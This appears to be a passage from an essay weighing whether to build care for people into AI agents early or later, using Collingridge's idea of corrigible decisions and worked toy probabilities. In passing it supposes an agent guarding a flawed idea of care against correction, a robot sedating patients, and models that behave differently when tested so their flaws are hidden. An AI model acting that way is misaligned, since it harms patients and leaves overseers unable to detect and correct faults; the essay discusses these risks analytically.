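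The car is a familiar example. In 1900, a government could easily have limited cars to certain streets, but few people foresaw traffic jams, smog, or suburbs where residents need a car. A century later people knew about these problems, but solving them meant rebuilding cities.

OpenAI's test for overstepping limits has a similar history, since the company wrote it after the Hugging Face hack had shown what to look for. The incident gave developers a concrete case to measure and train against, though someone could have imagined the danger earlier. The same may be true of concern for people. A designer in 2026 can guess that a robot might sedate its patients to keep them free of pain, but the more important faults may not occur to anyone until a robot with some kind of concern has worked with real patients.

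Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that, if mistaken, would be easy to recognise as such and to reverse. He called such decisions corrigible, a word that AI researchers later applied to agents. On this view, whether to act early or late matters less than whether an early decision can later be replaced with a better one.

### Committing now or waiting

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a design for concern chosen now has a 0.3 probability of being right, and one chosen later, after more research, has a probability of 0.8. Developers who wait can use the later design only if a retrofit is still possible by then. Let *q* be the probability that it is. Committing now succeeds with probability 0.3 and waiting succeeds with probability 0.8 × q, so waiting is better when

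0.8q > 0.3,

or when q exceeds 0.375.

These numbers are invented, but in general the threshold is the early chance of being right divided by the later one. If research goes badly and the later chance is only 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.75. People who want to wait therefore have to show both that the window will stay open and that developers will learn something important in the meantime.

The calculation also assumes that a wrong design is as bad as having no concern built in. If instead a right design is worth 1, no design 0, and a wrong design *w*, then committing now is worth 0.3 + 0.7w, and waiting is worth q × (0.8 + 0.2w).

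| Value of a wrong design (*w*) | Committing now | Waiting | Waiting is better if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.70q | 0 (always better) |
| −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.76q | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80q | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.85q | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.90q | 0.72 |

Whether flawed concern is better than none is partly a moral question. Unlike the rough robot, a robot that sedates its patients spares them pain, but it also takes away their waking lives. Byrnes makes the same comparison on a larger scale when he says that a future in which a superintelligence forces bliss on everyone is "not the worst possible future", although he wants to avoid it. People who expect an AI without concern to kill everybody may value even a badly flawed design fairly highly, and so favour early commitment, while those who expect such an AI to remain manageable will worry more about making a mistake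 permanent.

So far the calculation has assumed that an early choice is final. Suppose instead that developers build in a design now and replace it if it turns out to be wrong. Let *r* be the probability that they notice the fault and can still correct it, and suppose the replacement again has a 0.8 chance of being right. If a wrong design is worth no more than none, their chance of success is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × r, or 0.3 + 0.56r.

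If the early design makes later correction no harder, so that r equals q, starting early is always better. Even when a retrofit is certain to remain possible, starting early gives the developers two attempts, so it succeeds with probability 0.86, compared with 0.8 for waiting.

But an early design may well make correction harder. An agent with a mistaken idea of care has a reason to protect that idea, and people may hesitate to alter a machine that seems kind. Suppose q is 0.9. Waiting then succeeds with probability 0.72, and starting early is better only if r is above 0.75. An early design that reduces the chance of later correction from 90% to 70% is therefore worse than waiting. When a late retrofit is less likely to work, starting early can be better even if it makes correction much harder. If q is only 0.6, for example, starting early is better as long as r is above about 0.32.

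The value of *r* also depends on whether developers notice their mistakes. If they could always correct a flawed design but recognised one only half the time, *r* would be 0.5. Models that can tell when they are being tested lower *r* even if they don't resist correction, because their flaws are harder to find. Developers can raise it by improving the tests alone.

Developers can also choose how long to wait. The next table uses invented figures for how quickly they learn and how quickly the chance that a retrofit is still possible declines. Each year, that chance falls by a fifth in the slow case and by half in the fast case.

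| Years of waiting | Chance that the design is right | Chance of success, slow closing | Chance of success, fast closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

If the window closes slowly, the best time to commit is after about two years, when the developers have learned a good deal and lost few of their chances. If it closes quickly, they should commit at once, even though their design is probably wrong. Byrnes's scenario is closer to the fast case, at least once the first group has succeeded. Four years is too long to wait in both cases, because the last two years add little knowledge.

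Different companies can try different designs. Bengio argues that it would be foolish to spend all the money on one approach when nobody knows what will work. If three companies tried three different designs, each with an independent 0.3 chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The true figure would be lower if the designs shared a mistaken assumption, for example about how to measure suffering. Someone would also have to recognise which design had worked, and the other companies would have to adopt it. The longer they had spent building their products and tools around another design, the less willing they would be to switch.
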